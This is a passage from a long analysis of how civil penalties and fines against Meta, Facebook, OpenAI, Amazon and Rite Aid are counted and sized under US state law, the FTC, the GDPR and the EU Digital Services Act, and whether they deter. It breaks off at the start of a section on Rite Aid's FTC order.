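On 22 October 2026 Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. The attorney general's office, in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, accuses the company of helping to create and target fraudulent ads while assuring the public that it was fighting them. Horwitz and Paul (2026), in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, report that the state wants civil penalties for each violation, restitution, disgorgement, an order to address the ads and a court-appointed monitor. Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed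 more than 159 million scam ads in the past year. On 21 October a judge in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a privacy case, so the company may no longer expect that penalties won't exceed $1 billion.

Neither Rhode Island nor Santa Clara has publicly named a total. Rhode Island General Laws' *Civil penalties* sets a maximum of $10,000 per violation, so the total depends on how many violations the court counts. Rhode Island has about 1.1 million people, a third of 1% of the US population. Even if all of the $7 billion a year came from Americans, the state's share would be about $23 million, which 2,300 violations at the maximum penalty would match. One ad in the complaint promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions, according to *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026). This ad alone could cost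 Meta $20 million if the court counted each version as a violation, but the total might be far too small to matter if the court counted only Meta's own misleading statements about safety.

Rhode Island could therefore make scam ads unprofitable within its borders, but it would need 700,000 violations to offset $7 billion. Disgorgement has the same limit, though it would otherwise suit this case well because Meta's staff regarded punishment as certain. A state court would probably take back only the profit connected to that state, and Meta would keep the rest unless other states sued too.

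The European Union can impose a much larger penalty in a single case. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that Meta had probably broken EU law by failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission wants Meta to identify its advertisers, for example by verifying them, and to make scams easier to report. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), and can still contest them before the Commission decides.

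The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion for Meta, which is twelve times the largest penalty its staff had anticipated. The Commission found that the risk had remained largely unchanged through four annual assessments. If the riskiest scam ads earned $7 billion worldwide in each of those years, the maximum fine would exceed Meta's European revenue from them as long as Europe accounted for less than 43% of the total. But the Commission must base the fine on the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, and that list does not include what Meta earned from the ads.

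## New Mexico's penalties against Meta, counted by violation

Juries in New Mexico have twice decided how to count Meta's violations, which Rhode Island's courts have yet to do. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act allows a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation. Under that cap, Meta's penalties in 2026 were $375 million in a child safety case and $25 billion in a privacy case. The amounts differed largely because the two juries counted different things.

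Both cases concern deception, and the child safety case also concerns unsafe design. Neither jury measured how often an algorithm was wrong or penalized Meta for an algorithm's errors. How violations are counted still matters for inaccurate algorithms, because when software makes millions of decisions, a small change in what counts as one violation can change the total penalty by billions of dollars.

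### Teenagers who might have stayed away

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, accusing it of describing its platforms as safe while its recommendation systems steered children towards explicit material and predatory adults, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). The evidence included a figure close to an error rate. In an internal document from June 2019, Meta's staff reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers.

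However, the jury counted young users rather than bad recommendations. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, quotes the judge's instruction to count the people under 18 who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. In March 2026 the jury found 37,500 violations for deceptive or unfair practices and another 37,500 for unconscionable ones, which take grossly unfair advantage of people's lack of knowledge. It chose the maximum penalty for all 75,000.

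The state had asked for more than $2 billion. *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability* (Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift, 2026) explains that the state's lawyers multiplied $5,000 by 208,700 teenage users and then by two, for the two kinds of violation. That assumed every teenager would have left if Meta had been candid. The jury never explained its own figure of 37,500, but that is about a quarter of the state's teenagers, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case*. If so, New Mexico has only about 150,000 teenagers, and some of the 208,700 users were probably second accounts.

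The jury's method usefully ties the penalty to Meta's gain, since each teenager it counted was a user Meta would have lost by being honest. Meta's revenue in 2025 was a little over $200 billion. Even if all of it had come from Americans, that would be about $600 a person, or $3,000 for a teenager who used the platforms from 13 to 17. The penalty was $10,000 per teenager, so hiding the risks would have been unprofitable if Meta expected at least a 30% chance of paying. The gain could be larger if teenagers keep using the platforms as adults.

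In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid, who heard the second half of the case without a jury, ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. The money is meant to repair the harm, so it is not a civil penalty. Ortutay and Yu (2026), in *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory*, report that $420 million will pay for treatment and the rest for prevention, screening and other costs over five years. The state had wanted $953 million (Koch, 2026, *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*).

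Biedscheid also ordered changes to the platforms, including an end to overnight notifications for users under 18. He ordered Meta to keep improving its age-estimation software, try to build a model within two years that predicts whether a user is under 13, and ask the users it flags for proof of age, but he did not require strict age checks for everyone. A false positive makes an older user prove their age, and a false negative leaves a young child on the platform.

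### Everyone a statement might have reached

The privacy case arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data from about 87 million Facebook profiles and used it to target advertisements in the 2016 US election. New Mexico sued Meta in 2021. In September 2026 a jury found that 26 of 29 public statements by the company and its leaders were misleading. The statements dated from 2010 to 2021 and concerned users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of Facebook's rules and the company's promised investigation of the scandal.

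Jurors could count a violation for each New Mexican a statement was reasonably expected to reach, and the state did not have to prove that anyone had seen or relied on it (EconoTimes, *New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion Over Facebook Conduct*, 2026). The state argued that Facebook had deceived all 2.1 million residents, whether or not they used it, and the jury agreed on some counts. It found 43,899,720 violations, an average of about 1.7 million for each misleading statement. More than 18.1 million of these violations concerned the company's response to the scandal (Hendricks, *Potential $219 billion penalty*, 2026). The jury also found five unconscionable practices, so some reports give a total of 43,899,725.

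This time the judge, Francis Mathew, chose the amount. The maximum was about $219.5 billion.

| Proposal or order | Total | Per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's upper limit | $3.45 billion | $79 |
| The court's order | $25 billion | $570 |
| The state's request | $35–40 billion | $800–910 |
| Legal maximum | $219.5 billion | $5,000 |

Mathew found that the conduct justified the maximum penalty. He wrote that Facebook had kept making its promises after employees warned that it could not keep them, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). It had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but did so for two apps out of thousands.

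Mathew then cut the total by 89%, and news reports of his 20-page judgment do not explain why. At a hearing three weeks earlier, Meta's lawyers had argued that a massive fine would be unconstitutional. Mathew may have wanted a sum that could survive an appeal, but that is a guess.

### Seven ways to count

The table below applies the same $5,000 cap to the privacy case under different definitions of a violation. The numbers of people are estimates from the state, the judgment and news reports.

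| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading statement | 26 | $130,000 |
| A resident whose data Cambridge Analytica may have obtained | 350,000 | $1.75 billion |
| A resident whose data reached apps linked to misuse | 1.1 million | $5.5 billion |
| An active Facebook user in the state | 1.4 million | $7 billion |
| A resident | 2.1 million | $10.5 billion |
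| A statement, for each active user | 36.4 million | $182 billion |
| A statement, for each person it was expected to reach | 43.9 million | $219.5 billion |

The largest total is about 1.7 million times the smallest. Eric Goldman, a law professor, suspected "duplicative counting" and asked how many times the same company can dupe a single person (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). If an appeals court counted each resident only once, the $25 billion penalty would exceed the maximum of $10.5 billion.

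The state's approach is reasonable because nobody can prove which residents heard a promise that Facebook's leaders made in public and the press repeated. Requiring such proof would make the most widespread deceptions the hardest to punish. But that doesn't mean every resident heard all 26 statements, and a survey could have given the jury a better estimate.

The state would have found it much harder to use the child safety jury's method in the privacy case, because it would have needed evidence of how many people would have left Facebook if they had known the truth. If the child safety jury had counted every resident for both kinds of violation, the maximum penalty in that case would have been $21 billion.

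### What the count rewards

Suppose a screening algorithm makes ten million decisions a year and gets 1% of them wrong. If each error counts as a violation, the maximum penalty is $500 million, at $5,000 per violation. Halving the errors halves that maximum, so the firm has a reason to keep improving the algorithm. If the court counts the whole algorithm as one violation, the maximum is $5,000, and the penalty gives the firm no reason to repair it.

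If a court applied the privacy jury's method to a firm's claim that its algorithm is accurate, it would count the people who might have heard the claim, so the penalty would depend on the size of the audience rather than the error rate. Such a penalty would discourage false promises, which is worthwhile, but the firm could avoid future violations by dropping the claim and leaving the algorithm as it is.

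Counting errors has drawbacks too. Somebody has to detect them, whereas a firm's public statements are easy to find. A penalty of $5,000 would also be far too high for many small mistakes. If a court counted only the errors that a known and affordable repair would have prevented, the example would have 50,000 violations and a maximum penalty of $250 million. Courts will face the same choice of what to count under newer AI laws that cap penalties per violation.

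### Were the penalties larger than the gain?

Meta made about $60 billion in profit in 2025. The child safety penalty equals about two days of that profit, or six days with the $567 million added. The privacy penalty equals five months of profit and is 25 times the most that Meta's staff had expected the company to pay in penalties over scam ads.

The relevant comparison for deterrence is Meta's profit in New Mexico, not worldwide, because the courts were punishing only what happened in that state. New Mexico has about 0.6% of the US population. Even if Americans had generated all $60 billion of Meta's worldwide annual profit, the state's share would be about $370 million a year, or roughly $4 billion over the eleven years of misleading statements. The $25 billion penalty is six times that. Even on the extreme assumption that all of Meta's profit in the state depended on those statements,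 the penalty would have made the deception unprofitable if Meta had expected at least a one-in-six chance of paying it.

Mathew did connect the deception to Meta's business, writing that it "relates to the way in which Facebook induces people onto the platform", according to MediaPost's *Meta Fined $25B Over Privacy, Content Moderation* (2026). But the published accounts of the case contain no estimate of Meta's gain from the deception, so the penalty could be many times larger than deterrence within New Mexico requires.

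Facebook made the same statements to the rest of the country, where it paid much less. In August 2026, 48 states signed an $18 billion settlement covering both child safety and the Cambridge Analytica claims, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). That is less than $60 per resident, compared with about $11,900 in New Mexico. Hendricks gives a much lower figure, $459 million for 46 states and two territories, which may cover only part of the deal. A firm planning a nationwide deception would have to consider the total that all the states are likely to collect. If most of them settle for small amounts, the deception may be unprofitable overall only because of a very large penalty in one small state.

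### What a share price can show

Meta's shares fell by less than 0.5% in after-hours trading after the August ruling. In October they were up 2% after Mathew's order, on a day when the company was due to report its quarterly earnings. Neither ruling met the test set by the state's lawyers, who had argued that Meta would change only if the penalty was large enough to affect its share price.

Meta's share price is a poor test of the penalties' effect. The company's market value was $1.8 trillion in October (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The $942 million from the child safety case is about 0.05% of that, and the $25 billion for deceiving users is 1.4%. Ordinary daily trading can easily hide movements of that size.

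Share prices also respond only to surprises. Suppose that after the September verdict investors expected Meta to pay $15 billion. If they lowered their estimate to $10 billion after Mathew's order, because he had rejected the state's higher request and they thought an appeal would succeed, the company's value would rise by $5 billion. Meta would still be $10 billion worse off than if it had never faced the penalty.

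A sharp fall in the share price wouldn't have proved deterrence either. If a deception adds $40 billion to a company's value, a penalty that removes $25 billion still leaves the deception profitable. Where a violation earns little, as with Uber's taxi estimates, a penalty can deter without moving the share price.

### Constitutional limits

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits excessive fines, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that the ban applies to the states. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Court held that a fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. It refused to let the government keep all $357,144 that a traveller had failed to report when leaving the country, because the money was lawful and the failure to report it had done little harm.

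This test can conflict with a multiplier for undetected violations, because a court that looks only at the gravity of the offence may find the multiplied penalty excessive. Australia's High Court avoided this problem in the building union case by making deterrence the test instead.

Constitutional due process also limits extreme awards. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld penalties of $75 for overcharging passengers by 66 cents, reasoning that lawmakers could consider how many opportunities a railway had to break the rule. That reasoning supports penalties well above each victim's loss, which are useful against software that takes a little from many people.

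In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that total damages can violate due process even when the amount per call does not. The case was a private lawsuit over 1.85 million unlawful automated calls, and at $500 a call, the damages came to $925 million. The court told the trial judge to reconsider the total. The decision does not bind New Mexico's courts, but Meta makes a similar argument.

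The Constitution also limits who can impose civil penalties. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, could not use in-house judges to impose civil penalties for fraud, because the Seventh Amendment gave the defendant a right to a jury in federal court. That right does not bind state courts, and New Mexico used juries in both cases anyway.

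The ruling can reduce the expected penalty from federal agencies. A jury trial costs more than an in-house hearing, so an agency with a fixed budget may bring fewer cases or accept smaller settlements. The Court relied on the similarity between securities fraud and the traditional legal claim of fraud. By that reasoning, the right to a jury is clearer when a firm lies about its algorithm than when it honestly describes an inaccurate one.

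### Meta's appeals

Meta has said it will appeal in both cases. In the privacy case, its lawyers argue that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them, and that the law doesn't protect people who weren't using Facebook. They also invoke due process and the ban on excessive fines. C.J. Mahoney, the company's chief legal officer, called the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech".

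Peter Ormerod, a law professor, told Knauth and Novak Jones that the judgment against Meta is most vulnerable on whether a violation can count without proof that a particular person saw the statement or relied on it. Daryl Lim, another law professor, said the size of the penalty alone does not mean a court will overturn it, because state law allows a penalty for each wilful violation. If the state courts uphold the penalty, Meta could still take its constitutional arguments to the US Supreme Court.

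Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, expects an appeal to take three or four years. Meanwhile, the penalty grows by 15% a year, or about $10.3 million a day, so a failed appeal that lasted three years would add more than $11 billion. Meta would gain financially from delay only if it could earn more than 15% a year on the unpaid money or expected a large reduction in the penalty.

When Mathew set the penalty, he postponed the state's request for an order changing Meta's conduct and appointing an independent monitor. Torrez also wants lawmakers to rewrite the Unfair Practices Act, whose $5,000 cap has not risen with inflation for more than 50 years. A higher cap would make little difference in a case with 43.9 million violations, where the judge imposed only 11% of the maximum. It would matter more in a case like the child safety one, where the jury counted far fewer violations and wanted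 the maximum for each.

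## Large privacy fines in Europe and the United States

New Mexico's penalties depended on how two juries counted violations. European privacy law avoids this counting by capping fines at a percentage of a company's worldwide revenue, as does the EU's later AI Act. European regulators have announced billions of euros in privacy fines since 2018, and in 2019 the FTC made Facebook pay $5 billion. The companies' later conduct provides some evidence of whether large fines work, but it comes from a few cases rather than a statistical comparison like the one of American paper mills.

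### How regulators choose a sum below the cap

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. A regulator in each member country enforces it. The maximum fine for the most serious violations is €20 million or 4% of the firm's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For more technical violations, it is €10 million or 2%.

Within those limits, a fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The regulator weighs the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, the kinds of data involved, and how culpable and cooperative the firm was. It can also consider "financial benefits gained, or losses avoided". The US statute on the FTC's civil penalties does not list that factor, and the factors it does list are much like those for trucking companies.

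Stivers (2021), in *Monetary Remedies for Zero-Price Privacy Regulation*, observed that the European caps do not seem to limit fines in practice. Google's $57 million fine in 2019 was about 0.04% of its revenue, less than a hundredth of the cap. Regulators can also disagree widely about the right sum. Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021 only after the European Data Protection Board, where the national regulators meet, required a much larger fine than Ireland had first proposed.

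Italy's regulator, the Garante, came closer to the cap when it fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 over the launch of ChatGPT. Chiara (2025) reports in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* that the Garante based the fine on the nature and severity of the violations and on OpenAI's worldwide revenue, and treated the company's later corrections as a reason for leniency. The fine was 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 revenue, which implies revenue of about €950 million and a maximum fine of about €38 million. Chiara does not list OpenAI's gain among the factors.

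Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024) reported that OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period. If OpenAI gained only that revenue, a little over €750,000, the fine would have made the violations unprofitable as long as the chance of paying it was above about 5%. But ChatGPT was entirely free until OpenAI introduced a paid version in February 2023. By launching before it had dealt with the privacy rules, OpenAI may have gained users, conversations to train on and a lead over its rivals, none of which would appear in its Italian revenue.

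### Fines announced and fines paid

Under an arrangement called the one-stop shop, a company with its European headquarters in one EU country normally answers to that country's regulator for its conduct across the EU. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission has announced many of the largest fines. The commission has collected very little of the money, according to figures in The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026).

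| Year of the fines | Announced | Paid by January 2026 | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 | 0.05% |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 | 0.09% |
| 2025 | More than €530 million | €125,000 | 0.02% |
| Six-year total | €4.04 billion | About €20 million | 0.5% |

The Data Protection Commission explains that under Irish law, a firm owes nothing until a court confirms the fine, and the regulator cannot collect while an appeal is pending. After confirmation, the firm has 28 days to pay. Most of the €4 billion could therefore still reach the Irish treasury.

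Delay still benefits the firm. If a company earns 8% a year on its money and owes no interest on the fine, postponing payment for four years reduces the fine's real cost by about a quarter. On a €500 million fine, that saves roughly €130 million, far more than the lawyers are likely to charge, so an appeal can make sense even when the company expects to lose. New Mexico's penalty against Meta, by contrast, grows by 15% a year during the appeal.

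Companies also win some appeals. In 2021 Luxembourg's privacy regulator, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million over its targeted advertising, a record at the time (Reuters, *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine*, 2026). The country's Administrative Court annulled the fine on 12 March 2026. The CNPD (2026) reported that the judges had agreed with nearly all of its findings, including that Amazon had no valid legal basis for using personal data as it did. But the EU's highest court had since changed the case law, so the CNPD had to consider whether Amazon had been at least negligent. The CNPD can reassess the case, and Amazon may still be fined.

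Only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine, according to European Data Protection Board figures cited in PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Portugal's regulator opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines, worth €47,000 together. The 1.3% does not justify a multiplier of 77, because the cases include complaints of every size and merit, and a large company that breaks the law deliberately is surely more likely than average to be fined. On the other hand, the figure leaves out violations that nobody noticed.

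### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

In 2012 Facebook settled an FTC case by accepting an order not to mislead users about their privacy controls. The FTC opened a new investigation in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and concluded that the company had repeatedly broken the order. The FTC (2019) announced on 24 July 2019 that Facebook had agreed to settle by paying a $5 billion civil penalty and accepting new restrictions.

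Few penalties of any kind had been as large as the FTC's fine against Facebook. Polonetsky (2019) noted in *Statement by FPF CEO Jules Polonetsky* that it was more than 15 times the FTC's previous record for privacy and more than twice what a European regulator could have imposed. Benton Institute's *The FTC Fines Facebook* put it at about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit, but less than 1% of its market value.

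Investors seemed relieved by Facebook's $5 billion penalty. The company's share price rose when news of it leaked, according to MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court*, and The Washington Times (2019) described Wall Street as "unfazed" by the official announcement. But Facebook had told investors in April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the amount was no surprise. Investors may also have feared an order limiting how Facebook could use data, which would have reduced its revenue every year. The rise is better evidence that the settlement left Facebook's business model intact than that $5 billion was too small.

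Two of the FTC's five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, voted against the settlement. Chopra (2019) argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that the violations were "a direct result" of a business that earns money by tracking people and selling advertisers access to them. Both dissenters said that Facebook might have gained more than $5 billion from the violations, and Chopra complained that the majority did not cite "any methodology or analysis" of the gain. Slaughter would have taken the company to court.

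The FTC majority replied that it was "highly unlikely that any judge" would have imposed a penalty even remotely as large, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Announces $5 Billion Fine Against Facebook, Other Privacy Settlement Terms* (2019). The majority also valued the new order, which required Facebook to supervise app developers more closely and, in its view, reduced Mark Zuckerberg's power over privacy decisions. The FTC later said that the federal court that approved the settlement had called the penalty "by far" the largest ever obtained for the agency.

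Both sides could be right, since the majority was predicting what a court would order and the dissenters were asking what would make the violations unprofitable. A rough calculation suggests that the dissenters' worry was realistic. Facebook's revenue in 2018 was about $55 billion. If breaking the order raised revenue by 3%, the extra revenue at that level would have covered the penalty in about three years, and the order had been in force for longer than that. Nobody outside Facebook knows the true percentage, which could be much lower or higher, and the FTC has never published its calculation.

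The legal maximum does not explain the size of Facebook's $5 billion penalty either. In 2021 the FTC could seek about $43,000 for each violation of an order, and at that rate 116,000 violations would justify $5 billion. If even 1% of Facebook's 2.2 billion users counted as separate violations, the maximum would have been far higher.

Some critics thought the penalty was too high. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Facebook's $5 Billion Privacy Fine Almost Certainly Too High* noted that courts disagreed about whether the FTC could make companies give up their gains under the law it usually relied on. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that it could not. The FTC can still seek civil penalties when a company breaks an order, but it can no longer add a claim under that law for the company's gains.

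The dispute over Facebook's compliance continued after the new order. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had not fully complied with the order and that an independent assessor had found several gaps in its privacy programme. The agency also accused Facebook of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app, and proposed to stop the company earning money from the data of users under 18. The company, by then renamed Meta, dismissed the proposal as a political stunt. Some of the alleged conduct took place before the 2019 settlement, so the allegations only partly concern its behaviour after the penalty.

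### Why free services hide the harm and the gain

Stivers, a former deputy director of the FTC's Bureau of Economics, explains why a calculation like the one Chopra wanted is difficult. When a company charges for a product and lies about it, the price can be used to start estimating the harm and the gain. Suppose people pay $10 for an app because it promises privacy, and would have paid $7 without the promise. Each customer has lost $3, and the company has gained about that much per customer. If the app is free, the price would have been zero with or without the lie, so comparing prices doesn't measure either amount.

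Users of a free service give up time and data. Economists have reasonable methods for valuing time, but data is much harder to value. Some people mind being tracked far more than others, and the same disclosure can help one person and hurt another, as when a lender learns their credit scores. The worst consequences, such as identity theft or stalking, may come years later and be impossible to trace to one company.

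A company's gain from a free service usually comes from someone else, such as an advertiser, so it is a poor measure of the harm. Stivers gives the example of parents who do not want a website to track their children. The site's earnings from showing the children targeted advertisements have no obvious connection with how much the parents object. In 2019 YouTube paid $170 million over claims that it had collected children's data without their parents' consent. That was less than 1% of its 2020 advertising revenue, but the public cannot tell whether it exceeded what YouTube earned from the children's data.

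The FTC has had more success when people paid for privacy directly. It obtained $100 million from LifeLock, an identity protection company that the agency alleged had advertised its service deceptively.

However, the gain from a free service is hidden mainly from outsiders. Trivago was also free to travellers, and its records were enough to work out what it had earned from the false ranking to within a few million dollars. A company that sells advertising can likewise measure how much more advertisers pay when it uses the disputed data.

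Stivers suggests that regulators start with a presumption about the harm or the gain, based on whatever data they have, and let the company rebut it with sound evidence. In Facebook's case, the FTC could have presumed that a certain share of advertising revenue depended on the violations, and the company would have had to open its records to show that the share was lower. Stivers prefers penalties tied to harm because they give firms a reason to reduce it. For a free service, though, a presumption about the gain seems more practical.

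### False statements about real people

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are wrong. This standard is similar to the "reasonable procedures" that US law requires of credit reporting agencies. It is hard to apply to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate answers from learned patterns of language and sometimes produce false statements about real people.

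The best-known complaint came from a Norwegian man who learned that ChatGPT had described him as a convicted murderer. It said he had killed two of his children and tried to kill the third, and mixed this with true details of his life. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model to prevent inaccurate results. The group had already complained in Austria about ChatGPT's accuracy the year before, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Both complaints went to Ireland, and noyb reports that the Norwegian one was still pending 20 months after filing.

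Regulators first have to decide whether the rule covers such statements. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that an invented statement may not count as personal data, depending on whether it appears fictional or factual. A murder conviction attached to a man's full name and real circumstances clearly appears factual. Even then, the firm may have no single wrong record to correct, because the model generated the statement and may generate a different one later.

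OpenAI told the Garante that it tried to remove inaccurate information from its training data, trained its models to refuse requests for sensitive details about individuals, and let people report mistakes. The Garante still considered OpenAI in breach of the accuracy rule. It wanted OpenAI to warn users clearly that ChatGPT's text can be fluent but wrong.

These errors differ from the profitable faults in the earlier cases, since OpenAI has no obvious reason to want ChatGPT to call an innocent man a murderer. But OpenAI could reduce them by making the model refuse more questions about people, which might make it less useful to paying customers. A fine for inaccuracy would affect that trade-off, but no regulator has yet fined OpenAI for ChatGPT's false statements about people.

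### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for training its models without first identifying a legal basis, informing people poorly, failing to check users' ages, not reporting a data breach to the regulator and not carrying out a publicity campaign it had ordered. The fine did not cover inaccuracy, which the Garante regarded as a continuing violation. Ireland had to handle continuing violations because OpenAI by then had a base there, so the Garante sent that part of the case to Dublin.

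On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's entire fine against OpenAI without deciding whether the company had broken the law. The Garante had opened its formal proceedings in January 2024, and the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base in February. The court held that the case had passed to Ireland under the one-stop shop by the time the Garante issued its decision in November.

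The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that ended before February 2024. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board under which a case moves to the new lead regulator if there is no final decision yet. It also thought that distinguishing violations by when they ended would create too much uncertainty, because a court would have to examine them in detail to determine which regulator was allowed to investigate.

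*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, argues that taking the case away from Italy does not give it to another regulator, because Ireland may be unable to punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. If so, a company could launch a product in Europe from abroad, break the rules, and escape every pending fine by opening an office there before the first decision. The critique gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company without an EU base, which about a dozen European regulators are investigating. In the break-even formula, such a company could reduce its chance of paying for an unlawful launch to nearly zero, and no cap on fines would then be high enough to deter it.

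Having a single regulator does protect companies from being fined repeatedly for the same conduct, though. If all 27 EU countries had fined OpenAI the same 1.58% of its worldwide revenue, the total would have been about 43% of a year's revenue for one product launch. A better rule would keep the single regulator and state explicitly that it can punish what a company did before coming under its authority.

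The Garante had not decided whether to appeal when it received the judgment, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Unless a higher court reverses the ruling, Europe's only final penalty over the launch of ChatGPT will stay overturned.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI changed its product more than a year before the fine. On 30 March 2023 the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. Within weeks the company published a privacy notice, let people refuse the use of their data for training, and introduced age checks.

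Other companies have responded to orders or the threat of them. Amazon complied with the CNPD's order on targeted advertising while still fighting the €746 million fine. In June 2024, after the Irish regulator intervened, Meta agreed to pause its plans to train AI models on Europeans' public posts. It resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. X, formerly Twitter, permanently stopped using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok after the regulator took it to court in August 2024.

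This pattern is unsurprising, because a ban costs the company revenue from the first day, whereas the company can postpone a fine for years and perhaps avoid it altogether. But these cases can't show how much each measure contributed. Amazon faced an order and a record fine together, and it might have complied more slowly if it had faced only the order. The changes mostly concerned notices, consent and age, and did not make the companies' algorithms measurably more accurate.

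The effect on other companies is even less certain. Wilson (2019), in *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, said that the Facebook settlement would deter violations by Facebook "and other companies", but offered no evidence. Meta's own staff were not convinced, and five years later they expected the company to pay at most $1 billion over scam advertisements.

Cross-Border Data Forum credits the European investigations with pressing OpenAI and other AI companies to open European offices, appoint data protection officers and publish privacy policies for Europe. Deterrence may explain some of these changes. But a company with a European office also faces one regulator instead of dozens and, since the Rome judgment, may gain immunity for earlier violations. Companies could therefore have good reasons to open an office even if they don't intend to obey the law more closely.

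To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare a fined company's rivals with similar companies under a different regulator, before and after the fine, much as Shimshack and Ward compared paper mills in different states. To study algorithms this way, they would first need error rates measured at regular intervals.

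## Rite Aid's face recognition, disgorgement and the deletion of models

In several of the European cases, companies changed their products in response to an order while still contesting a fine. The FTC's case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, ended in an order with no fine. From 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters, and the software often picked out the wrong people. In December 2023 the company agreed to stop using the technology for five years and to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them.

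### Software that nobody had tested

Rite Aid kept a watchlist of tens of thousands of people it suspected of theft or other misconduct. Software compared camera images of shoppers with the photos on the list and alerted staff when the confidence score for a match passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors. The alerts generally did not show staff the score. For most people on the list, Rite Aid instructed staff to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

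The FTC (2023) alleged in its complaint that Rite Aid never tested the system's accuracy. The company did not ask its first vendor for test results and signed a contract in which the vendor disclaimed all responsibility for false identifications. It then ran a pilot without measuring how often the alerts were wrong. When it changed vendors, it again did not ask for test results. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

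Some of the alerts were obviously wrong. In five days, one photo produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. Staff in the Bronx added another photo in May 2020, and by July it had produced over 1,000 alerts, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff in one store searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another, they called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her to a photo of what staff described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

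No one knows what share of the alerts was wrong. Staff were supposed to record how each alert turned out, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they failed to do so for about two-thirds of them. They still recorded thousands of false positives in that time. The Bronx photo accounted for nearly 5% of all alerts while it was on the list, so the whole system must have produced more than 20,000 alerts in under three months.

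Unlike Trivago's ranking, a false alert earned Rite Aid nothing and could lose it a sale. The company saved money by not spending it on testing, better cameras and training, while innocent shoppers bore most of the harm. The FTC treated the failure to test and take other precautions as the unfair practice, so it did not need to prove an error rate. That removes the advantage a company might otherwise gain by not investigating its own mistakes.

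Rite Aid disputed some of the allegations. It told Retail Dive that it had used the technology in a limited number of stores and had stopped before the FTC began its investigation. The FTC alleged that the company stopped only after learning that press coverage was coming. If so, Rite Aid ended the practice because of the prospect of bad publicity, three years before the FTC took action.

### What the order required

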